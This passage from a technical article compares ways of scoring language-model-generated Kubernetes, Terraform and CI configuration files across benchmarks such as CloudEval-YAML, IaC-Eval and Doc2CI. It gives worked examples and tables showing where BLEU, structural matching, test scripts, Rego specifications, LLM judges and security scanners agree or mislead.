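apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: nginx-service # *
spec:
  selector:
    app: nginx
  ports:
    - name: http
      port: 80
      targetPort: 80
  type: LoadBalancer
```

The `# *` label means that the scoring program accepts any name. A label such as `# v in [2,3,4]` lists the acceptable values, and a value without a label has to match exactly. YAML parsers treat the labels as ordinary comments.

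The evaluation then runs in four steps:

1. A program removes any chat around the YAML. For Kubernetes problems, it also deletes everything above the line that contains `apiVersion:`.
2. The test script creates the Deployment from the prompt and waits for it to be ready.
3. The script applies the model's file and waits 15 seconds.
4. The script runs the minikube command that opens a Service in a browser, and searches the output for a message that `nginx-service` is opening. If the message is there, the file passes.

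The first step can break valid files. In the reordered Pod file from the worked example, `apiVersion` came last, so this step would delete everything except `apiVersion: v1`. Key order, which Kubernetes ignores, can therefore make a correct answer fail the test as well as lower its BLEU score.

### Scoring the text and the data

The three text scores are BLEU, edit distance and exact match. The published BLEU figure is the average of per-file scores computed with NLTK, not corpus-level BLEU. The edit distance score is 1 minus the share of lines that would have to change. Because lines include their leading spaces, this score would be lower for the file with the misplaced `securityContext`, but it would also be lower for a file with harmless wider indentation.

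The next two scores are structural matches, so a program parses both files before comparing them. Key-value exact match is 1 if the data are identical and 0 otherwise. It ignores key order, but also the labels. Key-value wildcard match uses the labels and gives partial credit through intersection over union, the number of items that both files contain divided by the number that occur in either:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

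Counting each value together with its path as one item, the reference above has eight items. Suppose a model returns this file:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: nginx-lb
spec:
  type: LoadBalancer
  selector:
    app: nginx
  ports:
    - port: 80
```

This answer is correct because a single port needs no name and `targetPort` defaults to the value of `port`. All six items in the file match, since any Service name is allowed, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75.

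Another model might copy the reference but write `port: 8080`. Seven items match. The output's 8080 and the reference's 80 count as separate items, so the union has nine items and the score is 7/9, or 0.78. The BLEU scores in the table use whitespace splitting and leave out the label.

| Answer | BLEU | Key-value exact | Wildcard match | Test script | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short file, named `nginx-service` | 0.56 | 0 | 0.75 | Pass | Yes |
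| Short file, named `nginx-lb` | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 | Fail | Yes |
| Reference with `port: 8080` | 0.87 | 0 | 0.78 | Pass | No |

Each of the six scores is wrong for at least one of these answers. Wildcard match handles the name properly, but a label can only mark a value as variable, not a line as optional, so the short file loses a quarter of its credit. The test wrongly requires the name `nginx-service`, which isn't in the prompt, and fails to check the port.

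The other two sample problems in the paper have similar faults. In one, the user asks for a file that requests CPU and memory for a container. The reference sets limits instead, which is acceptable because Kubernetes copies a limit to a missing request. But the test script checks only the limits, so a file that sets only the requests, as the user asked, fails. The script also checks that two environment variables exist but not that their values are correct.

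In the third problem, the model must repair a broken Ingress, a resource that routes web traffic from outside the cluster. The Ingress in the user's file is named `test-ingress`, but the test script looks for `minimal-ingress`, the name used in the Kubernetes documentation, so a model that fixes the fault and keeps the user's name fails.

Three samples are too few to show how common these mistakes are among the 337 tests, but they do show that a test script, like a reference query in SQL, is one person's version of the task and can be wrong. The mistakes should affect comparisons between models less than they affect pass rates, since every model is tested with the same scripts, although a model that has memorized names from the documentation has an advantage.

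### What the scores say about twelve models

| Model | BLEU | Text exact match | Key-value exact | Wildcard match | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.641 | 0.515 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.612 | 0.075 | 0.154 | 0.601 | 0.412 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.537 | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.506 | 0.322 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.276 | 0.085 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.265 | 0.067 |
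| WizardCoder 34B | 0.238 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 0.056 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.289 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| WizardCoder 15B | 0.217 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.226 | 0.026 |
| Llama 7B | 0.106 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.023 |
| Llama 13B (LoRA) | 0.101 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.154 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.015 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.179 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.142 | 0.012 |

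(PaLM 2's scores leave out the Chinese problems, which its interface did not support.)

GPT-4 passes 521 of the 1,011 tests and GPT-3.5 passes 417, so GPT-4 solves a quarter more problems and its pass rate is 0.103 higher. Their BLEU scores differ by only 0.017, about as much as a change of tokeniser can cause, so the two models would look almost equal to anyone comparing them by BLEU.

Structural scores can also fail to reflect test results. The workshop version of CloudEval-YAML includes GPT-4 Turbo and covers only the original 337 problems. GPT-4 Turbo passes 56.7% of the tests and GPT-4 passes 53.1%, but their BLEU scores are nearly equal, at 0.648 and 0.646. On wildcard match, the structural score, GPT-4 Turbo is slightly behind GPT-4, at 0.673 against 0.675.

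GPT-4 scores 0.092 when an answer's text must match the reference exactly, 0.198 when only its data must match, and 0.515 on the tests. The gaps between these scores measure how many acceptable answers each stricter comparison rejects. The first gap needs no assumption about the tests. Files with identical text hold identical data, so the difference of 0.106 is the share of answers that have the reference's data in different text. The text might differ in key order, quotation marks, indentation or comments.

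The second gap is 0.317. Of all answers, 51.5% passed their tests, but only 19.8% had the same data as the reference. So at least 31.7% of all answers passed with data that differed from the reference, which is more than three in five of the passing answers. The share is higher if some answers with identical data failed, for example because a download timed out.

The claim that key-value exact match rejects three in five correct answers assumes that every file that passes the test is correct. The `port: 8080` file has different data and is wrong, yet it passes. Some of the 31.7% will be files like that, and others will be files with a different name or an extra harmless field.

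In an example from the *CloudEval-YAML* project's instructions, GPT-3.5's answer to a Pod problem passes its test but scores 0 on both exact-match metrics, 0.69 on BLEU and 0.73 on wildcard match. In the same printout, GPT-3.5's average BLEU over all its answers, most of which fail, is 0.63.

GPT-4 also does worse on longer files, passing about 62% of the tests when the reference has fewer than 30 lines and 24% when it has more. This fits the earlier calculation that the chance of a fully correct file falls steeply with length. However, many of the long references are for Envoy, where GPT-4 passes only 10% of the tests, so unfamiliarity with Envoy may explain part of the drop.

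### The order of the models

BLEU's ranking of models agrees with the tests' ranking much better than its small score gaps suggest. It puts 60 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the tests. Five of the six exceptions are pairs among the four weakest models. Both Code Llama models beat Llama 7B and Llama 13B on BLEU but pass fewer tests, and Code Llama 13B beats the smaller Code Llama model on BLEU but not on the tests. These four models pass between 12 and 23 problems each, so their order under the tests is largely due to chance.

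In the sixth exception, WizardCoder 34B passes 57 tests and Llama 2 7B passes 27, but Llama 2 7B has the higher BLEU. On the original English problems alone, WizardCoder leads on both measures in the workshop version. It passed only two tests on the Chinese versions, compared with 24 on the originals. Its poor answers to the Chinese versions lowered its average BLEU from 0.332 to 0.238, while its good results on the shortened problems kept it ahead on tests.

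Wildcard match also orders 60 of the 66 pairs correctly. In the workshop version, with 13 models, the correlation with test scores is 0.95 for wildcard match, 0.93 for BLEU and 0.87 for edit distance. Xu and colleagues conclude that wildcard match is the best substitute, although it needs labels. The choice of models partly explains the high correlations. Four closed models pass 36% to 57% of the tests and nine open ones pass less than 9%, so any score that separates the two groups will correlate well. Among the nine open models alone, the correlation for BLEU is 0.83.

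Key-value exact match makes fewer mistakes than either, reversing three pairs and tying one. But its scores for the lower half of the table depend on a few matching files. Code Llama 7B has one match in 1,011 answers, so one more lucky match would double its score.

### Predicting the tests from cheaper scores

Since the text and data scores follow the test results fairly well, Xu and colleagues tried to predict the test results from them. They collected more than 4,000 files from the 12 models and trained a classifier, made of many small decision trees, to predict from a file's scores whether it would pass. To simulate a new model, they hid one model's test results, trained on the other 11, and compared the predicted pass rate with the real one. They repeated this for every model.

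The predictions kept most models in the right order, apart from WizardCoder 34B and Code Llama 7B. Most predicted pass rates were off by 5% to 30% of the true value, and the worst by as much as 80%. A 20% error on GPT-4's rate of 0.515 would be 0.103, equal to its lead over GPT-3.5, but for a model that passes 2% of the tests, even an 80% error is less than two percentage points.

These errors are for whole models, where a file wrongly predicted to pass can offset one wrongly predicted to fail. Predictions for single files are likely to be less accurate. The method also relies on new models resembling old ones. If a model wrote correct files in an unusual style, they would get low text scores and the classifier would predict that they fail.

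The researchers then used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs, to see which scores mattered most. Wildcard match was the most important and accurate. BLEU and edit distance were also important, but noisy. This fits the Service example, because wildcard match ignores the layout and the free choices that BLEU counts as errors.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the classifier gives a rough idea of the ranking, but that accurate evaluation still needs the tests. Using the classifier also takes preparation, since every problem still needs a reference, wildcard match needs labels, and the classifier needs thousands of files already run through the tests.

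### What the tests cost

Scoring all 1,011 answers on text and data takes 21.9 seconds. Running the tests takes more than 10 hours on one machine, because each test needs a fresh environment and has to download container images and wait for programs to start. With 64 machines, each with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, the researchers ran them all in less than 30 minutes.

The time fell by a factor of about 20, not 64. Running tests in parallel made the evaluation 13 times as fast, with the machines sharing a 100 Mbps internet connection. Keeping one local copy of each container image, so that each machine didn't have to download its own, made it another 1.6 times as fast.

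One full run of the tests cost $0.71 on a single discounted cloud machine, $2.20 on 64 of them and $5.51 on 64 at the standard price. Generating GPT-3.5's answers cost $0.60. Most of the effort went into creating the dataset, which took more than 1,200 hours, or about three and a half hours per original problem. BLEU would also have needed the problems and reference answers, so the test scripts account for only part of that time.

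If a model makes several attempts, a test can also pick out one that works, which BLEU can't do for a new request because there is no reference yet. GPT-3.5 with six attempts per problem solved more problems than GPT-4 with one, at a time when GPT-4 cost 30 times as much per token.

An evaluator can also save time by running the cheap checks first. The workshop version sorts the answers to the 337 original problems by how far they got:

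| Result | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, or fewer than three lines | 8 | 0 |
| No `kind` field | 1 | 2 |
| Incomplete YAML | 42 | 88 |
| Valid YAML, wrong `kind` | 30 | 37 |
| Right `kind`, fails the test | 77 | 180 |
| Passes the test | 179 | 30 |

A parser and a check of the `kind` field would have found 81 of GPT-4's 158 failures without a running cluster. (For Envoy files, which have no `kind`, the researchers looked for another standard field.) The other 77 have the right kind of resource but the wrong contents. Some of these probably break the schema, so a validator could catch them too.

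Newer work makes more use of this middle ground. *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) evaluates Kubernetes files in four stages: parsing, a strict schema check by kubeconform (a validator that needs no cluster), a limited set of semantic rules, and a minimal set of critical policy checks. Its main score is the share of files that pass every stage. It also reports structural exact match and uses BLEU only as an auxiliary measure. The strict schema check would reject the misplaced `securityContext` that BLEU scored as perfect. But the pilot didn't send files to a Kubernetes server, even for a dry run, so its scores don't measure whether the containers would start.

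### Matching JSON by its key paths

Structural match also works for JSON, and a recent benchmark shows how much the result depends on which parts of the data are compared. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on creating tools for AI agents. A tool here is a program with a declared name and inputs that an agent can call, and it usually returns JSON. Each of the benchmark's 9,441 unit tests calls a tool with fixed inputs and compares its output with an expected output.

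Half of each test's score comes from the key paths, the routes from the top of the data to each entry, such as `booking.rooms[0].price`. P is the share of the output's paths that also occur in the expected output, R is the share of the expected paths that occur in the output, and the structured score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the output isn't valid JSON, this score is 0. Values play no part in it. Suppose a tool should return the following:

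```json
{"city": "Oslo", "nights": 3, "total": 450, "currency": "EUR"}
```

The table compares the key-path score with intersection over union on the values, as in wildcard match without any labels.

| Output | Key-path score | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| `total` is 45 instead of 450 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All four values wrong | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| `currency` missing, the rest correct | 0.86 | 0.75 |

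A tool that returns a wrong total, or gets every value wrong, has a higher key-path score than one that leaves out the currency. The other half of the test score is meant to cover the contents by measuring how similar the embeddings of the two outputs are. An output with all four values wrong still gets at least 0.5 overall. For the output with a missing zero, the two texts are nearly identical, so its overall score is probably close to 1.

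Some leniency about values is sensible, because a tool that searches for holiday rentals will return different listings next month, and comparing every value would then fail a working tool. CloudEval-YAML handles this with labels in the reference that mark which individual values may vary. The key-path score in effect labels every value in the file `# *`. This avoids the labelling work, but the test can no longer distinguish a price that has changed since the reference was written from one that the tool has calculated wrongly.

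Xia and colleagues describe the unit-test figures in the main text as the share of tools that pass, but the appendix defines them as averages of the similarity score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.421 on the standard tests when it could run and repair its own code. Under the appendix's definition, this doesn't mean that 42% of the outputs were right, and we can't work out how many were without a pass mark.

In the benchmark's last stage, a fixed agent uses the finished tools to carry out tasks, and a language model evaluates the outcome. A wrong total can count against the tool at this stage if the task depends on that total and the model detects the error.

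## IaC-Eval: checking a Terraform plan against the user's intent

An evaluator can throw away a small Kubernetes cluster after every test. Terraform files usually describe servers, networks and databases in a commercial cloud, where even a simple setup can take minutes or hours to deploy. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *IaC-Eval*, avoid that wait by checking the plan that Terraform draws up before it builds anything. (IaC stands for infrastructure as code, the practice of describing such systems in files.)

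### What a Terraform plan contains

A Terraform file consists mainly of resource blocks. Each block describes one piece of infrastructure, and its attributes set the details. This file asks for a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud, AWS, and turns on versioning, which keeps old copies of files that someone overwrites or deletes:

```hcl
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "example" {
  bucket_prefix = "logs-"
}

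resource "aws_s3_bucket_versioning" "example" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.example.id
  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

The first quoted word is the resource type. The second is a label that the writer chooses and that matters only inside the file. The expression `aws_s3_bucket.example.id` refers to the bucket, so Terraform creates the bucket first and then applies versioning to it. Such references link the resources into a dependency graph.

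`terraform validate` checks the file against the schemas of the resource types. `terraform plan` also resolves references and variables, compares the file with what already exists in the cloud account, and lists everything it would create, change or delete. Some values, such as the bucket's full name, stay unknown because Terraform hasn't created the bucket yet.

### A specification for a database proxy

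IaC-Eval contains 458 AWS tasks, which took 1,720 hours to prepare. Each task has a request in English, one correct Terraform file, and an intent specification that an expert wrote in Rego, a language for rules about structured data. Companies normally use Rego for general policies, such as a ban on public storage, but each IaC-Eval specification covers a single request. It describes a range of acceptable answers and averages 37.5 lines.

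A model's output has to pass two stages. First, `terraform plan` must succeed. Then Open Policy Agent, a program that applies Rego rules, compares the plan with the specification.

One task asks for a database cluster with a proxy, which sits between applications and the database and shares out a pool of connections. The specification fixes which resources the answer needs, and treats their details in different ways:

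| Detail | Terraform's rule | What the specification accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Type of database the proxy serves | Required, from a fixed list | Only the values that fit the request |
| Time before the proxy closes an idle connection | Optional | 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, because the request sets a limit |
| Daily backup window | Optional | Any time of day, as long as the file sets one |
| Role that gives the proxy its permissions | Required | Any role whose policy isn't empty |

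Terraform rejects a proxy without a database type, so the specification only has to check the value. But it accepts a proxy without a timeout, so the specification must check both that a timeout is set and that its value is right. If a model gives the timeout in minutes and writes 30, the plan would still have no errors, but the proxy would drop idle connections after 30 seconds. The specification allows any backup time because the request mentions mornings only as an example.

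As the last row shows, the specification doesn't check the contents of the role's policy, which determines what the proxy may do. A role without permission to read the database password would pass, but the proxy couldn't log in. Kon and colleagues deliberately left such parts unchecked because one resource can depend on a long chain of others, and specifying every link by hand would be impractical.

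### BLEU ranks the models correctly but not the programs

The researchers generated 20 programs per task with each of eight models. They also scored the programs with BLEU, CodeBERTScore (which compares token embeddings), and GPT-4 as a judge. All figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | BLEU | CodeBERTScore | Accepted by GPT-4 judge | Passed both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.49 | 83.39 | 61.79 | 19.36 |
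| WizardCoder 33B | 15.22 | 80.50 | 28.72 | 8.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.52 | 77.26 | 34.49 | 7.99 |
| Magicoder 7B | 14.22 | 79.49 | 23.14 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 11.96 | 78.90 | 19.72 | 3.43 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 11.47 | 78.64 | 11.97 | 2.99 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 11.18 | 76.46 | 9.83 | 2.01 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 9.31 | 70.22 | 7.18 | 1.97 |

BLEU puts all eight models in the same order as the pass rate, so its model-level agreement is perfect here. CodeBERTScore gets 25 of the 28 pairs right. The size of the gaps is still misleading. GPT-4 passes more than six times as often as CodeLlama 34B, but its BLEU is only 1.6 times as high. (GPT-4's BLEU and pass rate are close to each other by coincidence.)

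For single programs, the scores are much less useful. Correct and incorrect programs differ on average by only 8.3% in BLEU and 6.9% in CodeBERTScore. Kon and colleagues don't say whether these are points or relative differences, which matters a lot when the scores are below 20. If the BLEU gap applied to GPT-4 as points, its correct programs would average about 25 and its incorrect ones about 17. As a relative difference, the averages would be about 20 and 18. Some of the gap may come from easy tasks, where programs are more often correct and probably closer to the reference.

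The bucket file helps to explain why BLEU is so low even for correct programs. If a model labels both resources `logs` instead of `example`, three of the 22 tokens change, because the reference to the bucket also contains the label. BLEU falls to 0.61, although AWS would create the same infrastructure. If the model keeps the labels but writes `"Suspended"` instead of `"Enabled"`, BLEU is 0.89, although AWS would keep no old copies. `terraform plan` accepts both files, but a specification that requires the status `Enabled` rejects only the second.

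More than half of IaC-Eval's reference files have over four resources and over 42 lines, so a correct program has many more chances to differ from them harmlessly. It can also use a different service from the single reference and share little text with it. Kon and colleagues count nearly a dozen ways to create an "AWS database". Every Kubernetes file needs the same few fields, which may be why GPT-4's BLEU was 63 on CloudEval-YAML. Differences in tokenisation could also contribute, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

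### When the plan succeeds and the specification fails

About half of the programs that passed the plan stage failed the intent specifications. Their resources were valid and their references were consistent, but they would have built something other than what the user asked for.

Some of them may have been correct, because the specifications have faults too. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, reviewed all 458 specifications and corrected 117 that contained errors or allowed only one way of writing the answer. They also ran the benchmark's own reference files, and only 59% passed `terraform plan`. Kon and colleagues had tested the files before publication, so later changes to Terraform and its AWS plugin may explain some failures. Errors in the reference files don't affect the two-stage check, which doesn't use them, but they can raise the BLEU score of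 a model that repeats them.

After the corrections, Nekrasov and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a program that imitates AWS on a local computer. Of the 458 files GPT-4o wrote, 170 were technically valid and 124 also met the specification. The invalid files produced 774 error messages, and 94.5% of these were schema errors, most often an argument that the resource type doesn't have.

In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) updated 186 of the tasks for current versions of Terraform and corrected other faults. The table shows results for first attempts made without access to documentation.

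| Study | Model | Plan succeeded | Also met the specification | Planned files that the specification rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.1% | 27.1% | 27% |
| Jouini | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 41.4% | 19% |
| Jouini | GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 62.4% | 19% |
| Jouini | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 18.8% | 14.0% | 26% |

GPT-4o scores 14 points higher in Jouini's version than in the other version, so much of any apparent progress on IaC-Eval can come from changes to the tasks, specifications and prompts. GPT-5.4's 21-point lead over GPT-4o is better evidence of progress, because both models were tested on the same version. The specifications also reject a smaller share of planned files than in 2024, probably because the models are stronger and the specifications are less strict.

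Jouini then let GPT-4o search the documentation and make up to three more attempts after seeing the errors. It solved 84.4% of the tasks, and the specifications rejected 14 of the 29 files that still failed. When Jouini put the text of the specification in the prompt, 11 of those 14 passed. Their specifications had required labels, such as `example`, that the request never mentioned. BLEU similarly lowers the score of the `logs` version of the bucket file, but here a correct answer fails completely. The other three rejections came from two sets of contradictory rules and one rule that checked the wrong place.

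A file can also fail the plan stage for reasons unrelated to its quality. Jouini traces the seven remaining plan failures to tasks for Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs. In these tasks, the file refers to a program archive that doesn't exist in the test environment.

### Language models as judges

A language-model judge needs neither a reference nor a specification. In Kon and colleagues' test, GPT-4 accepted 61.79% of its own programs, but only 19.36% of all the programs it wrote were correct.

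Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts. Across the leading models, the judge's precision was between 10% and 30%. The paper shows recall only as a chart, but the two percentages for GPT-4 limit what recall could be for that model. Even if the judge accepted every correct program, its precision would be 31%. If its precision were 10%, it would have accepted only about a third of the correct programs.

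The faults in the original specifications make the judge look somewhat worse than it was, because it may have accepted correct programs that the specifications rejected. But these faults can't explain most of the gap. If the specifications rejected half of the GPT-4 programs that Terraform could plan, then Terraform could plan about 39% of GPT-4's programs. The judge must then have accepted at least 23 of every 100 programs that Terraform couldn't plan.

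Newer judges are stronger, but researchers often use them where nothing else checks the answer. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Mitsubishi Electric ran 11 models on all 458 IaC-Eval requests, giving each model up to five attempts to produce a file that passed validation. GPT-5.1 then rated how well the file met the request, from 1 to 5, and gave most files from recent OpenAI models a 5. The researchers didn't run the Rego specifications, so these ratings don't show how many files would pass them. They suspect that GPT-5.1 may favour output from OpenAI's models, because the best-rated open model also came from OpenAI.

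*GenSIaC* (2025) also uses GPT-4 to measure functional correctness. The prompt defines 0 as failing all possible tests and 4 as passing them all, but GPT-4 guesses the score without running any tests.

A high rate of agreement with human reviewers can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In *Multi-IaC-Eval*, Davidson, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a judge to check whether automatically written edits to infrastructure files matched the requests. On 60 samples, the judge agreed with experienced reviewers 91.6% of the time, but it had approved 96% of all the edits, so a judge that approved everything would probably have agreed nearly as often. The correlation between the judge and the reviewers, 0.64, is more informative.

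A language model's reliability as a judge also depends on the question. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, had three cloud-security practitioners and a language model assess a sample of requests for infrastructure. The model matched the human consensus 94.4% of the time on whether a request contained invented facts (κ = 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only 27.8% of the time on whether the parts of the architecture fitted together (κ = 0.18). The practitioners didn't agree much with one another on the second question either. Shaw tested the judge on requests, not generated files, but judging Terraform files requires the same kind of architectural decision. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges of code more generally as promising but fragile, because their verdicts change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

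### Checking for security problems

A file can do what the user asked and still be unsafe, for example by opening a database to the internet. Security scanners look for such problems without deploying anything. Hase and colleagues used Checkov, which checks infrastructure files against a list of rules, and found roughly five to fifteen violations per file. About 70% were low severity or informational, and none were critical.

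Models that wrote more resources had more Checkov violations. Files from GPT-5.1-codex-mini had 3,440 violations in total, while those from the much older CodeLlama 7B had 2,227. The totals also leave out files that don't parse, which Checkov can't assess, so CodeLlama's lower total doesn't mean its code was safer.

Hase and colleagues also calculated precision and recall for the resource types in each file, measured against the reference. If a model adds encryption settings and a block on public access to the bucket file, it writes four resources where the reference has two. Recall is 1 because both reference resources are there, but precision is only 0.5, even though the additions make the bucket safer. This may be why some newer models had lower precision than older ones.

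In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) ran seven models' output for 17 IaC-Eval tasks through Terraform and two scanners, Checkov and Trivy. The plan column covers only files that passed `terraform validate`. The scanner columns show results for prompts that listed the scanners' rules by number. A file passed only if the scanner reported no problems, not counting low-severity ones from Trivy.

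| Model | Passed `validate` | Planned | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 73.1% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 81.6% | 0.8% | 0% |

(The paper uses the name Claude Opus 4, but the model identifier it lists is for Opus 4.5.)

GPT-5.4 ranks first on validation but last of the four on planning. WizardCoder passes validation almost as often as Gemini, but hardly any of its files pass a scanner. When the prompt did not include security instructions, no files from the three closed models passed Checkov.

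Of the 413 plan failures, 346 happened because the file declared a variable, such as a name for the user to fill in, without a default value. That stops an automatic test, but in a real project the user would supply the value. Checkov also rejected many files because its rules are strict. The two rules that files broke most often require storage buckets to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region. The bucket file above would break both, but someone storing ordinary logs may need neither.

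Shaw ran three scanners on 1,196 generated files and 634 written by people. Small files have more findings per resource than large ones, so Shaw compared only files of similar size. All the model configurations had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The prompts explain part of this gap, because 52 of the 100 requests asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins. Without those requests, every model still had at least 2.4 times as many as the human files. Models that passed schema validation more often had neither more nor fewer findings per resource.

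Some mistakes appear only when somebody deploys the file. Hase and colleagues give the example of a service that AWS doesn't offer in the chosen region, which a validator may miss. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) therefore checks the format, runs a linter and then deploys the result. Deploying brings back the cost that IaC-Eval was designed to avoid. It can also expose an insecure setup to the internet, if only for a few minutes, though scanning the file first reduces that risk.

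### Tests for changes to existing code

Most infrastructure work changes something that already exists. Overlap scores are as weak for these changes as they are for bug fixes, where an unedited copy of the input already scores high.

Multi-IaC-Eval tests such changes, as well as writing from scratch, in three formats: Terraform, CloudFormation (AWS's own template language), and the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets developers describe AWS infrastructure in ordinary programming languages. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results with one attempt and with a retry loop, in which the model receives errors from a linter and Checkov and tries again. The judge compares the output with the reference.

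| Format | Passed the linter, one attempt | Passed the linter, with retries | Judge's score, one attempt | Judge's score, with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform | 17.5% | 100% | 2.43 | 2.39 |
| CloudFormation | 69.3% | 98.5% | 2.40 | 2.23 |
| CDK | 75.9% | 95.8% | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The retries fixed nearly everything the linter could find but barely changed the judge's scores. The pass rates above 95% therefore measure how well a model responds to error messages, and are weak evidence that it made the requested change.

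Text similarity was misleading for two of the formats, Terraform and CloudFormation. Claude's files in both received the highest judge scores of the three models tested, but they also needed the most edits to match the reference. Davidson and colleagues didn't deploy any of the files, so the judge's scores are the only evidence that the changes were right.

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) uses tests instead. Its 100 tasks come from real CDK projects that average ten files each. A model receives the whole project and an instruction, and writes the missing code. CDK then turns the project into a CloudFormation template without deploying it, and unit tests check that the template has the right resources, permissions and connections. Language models drafted most of the tasks and tests, and engineers reviewed them to make sure any valid solution could pass.

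| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved after brief feedback | Solved after full test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 44% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 41% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 40% | 48% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 scored highest, at 65%, when given full test output and access to AWS documentation. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do considerably better.

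The full test output often contains the exact values that the tests expect, so a model can copy them without working out why its answer was wrong. That may account for much of the 20-point difference between the two kinds of feedback for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first-attempt scores are a better guide to new work, where nobody has written the tests yet and the user has no list of correct values.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 53% of the individual tests on its first attempt but solved only 34% of the tasks, so many of its failed attempts were partly correct.

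Tarasova and colleagues warn that code can pass every test and still be wasteful or insecure, and suggest adding scanners and cost estimates. But the checks can conflict. One of their tasks is to let a program use every function of a speech-to-text service on all resources. A correct solution has to grant those broad permissions, so a scanner with a rule against them would reject it.

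## Doc2CI: build files that resemble the reference but break the schema

The services that build and test software have no common equivalent of Terraform's plan, so an evaluator who doesn't want to run their build files has to rely on weaker checks. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) generated 53,808 build files and compared eight similarity scores with two of these checks, whether a file parses and whether it follows the schema.

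Continuous integration (CI) means merging developers' changes often and building and testing the software automatically after each one. A YAML file in the project lists what the CI service should run. This one is for GitHub Actions:

```yaml
on: push
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: make test
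```

The `on` line starts a run whenever someone uploads new code. The `permissions` block lets the run read the code and write to the project's issues (bug reports and requests). The only job gets a fresh Linux machine, fetches the code with a ready-made action (`uses`) and then runs a command (`run`). GitHub calls such a file a workflow and requires it to be in the project's `.github/workflows` folder.

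CircleCI, GitLab CI and Travis CI do much the same work, but their configuration files use different keys and layouts. A model that mixes up two services can therefore write a sensible-looking file that neither service accepts.

### A benchmark built from documentation

Ghaleb's program crawled the official documentation of the four services and paired each explanatory passage with the YAML example beside it. Removing exact duplicates left 3,363 pairs. In each pair, the passage is the request and the example is the reference.

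Each of 16 models answered every request. Fourteen were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI (2026) retired from ChatGPT in February, six months before the study appeared. The strongest models of 2026 would probably do better, so the study is more useful for comparing the measures than for judging what AI can do.

The main similarity score is the cosine similarity between an embedding of the whole output and one of the reference, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Ghaleb chose it to reduce the effect of harmless changes such as reordered keys. The other seven scores are BLEU, CrystalBLEU (which ignores the most common n-grams), ROUGE-L, chrF, a second embedding score, a comparison of the parsed YAML trees, and an edit similarity calculated after converting both files to a standard form. An output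 is an exact match if its edit similarity is 1.

The eight scores rank the models in broadly similar orders. Rank correlation with cosine similarity ranges from 0.73 for CrystalBLEU to 0.92 for chrF and the second embedding score, with BLEU in between. This agreement is weak evidence that any of the scores is right, because all eight use the same references and share the references' faults.

An output passes the parse check if it loads as a YAML mapping, under rules that keep `on` as text instead of a boolean. It passes the schema check if it also fits the service's published schema.

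### What the two checks caught

Of the outputs, 97.1% parsed as YAML but only 70.8% fit the schema, so more than a quarter were readable YAML with missing, misplaced or illegal keys. The parse rate varied little between models, from 94.0% to 99.0%, but schema validity ranged from 43.6% for Gemma2-9B to 87.8% for GPT-4.1.

Cosine similarity and schema validity are nearly uncorrelated across the 16 models. The two metrics also lead to opposite conclusions about whether training on program code helps. The general open models average 0.605 on cosine similarity and the code-trained ones 0.591, but 73.8% of the code-trained models' files fit the schema, compared with 65.0% of the general models' files.

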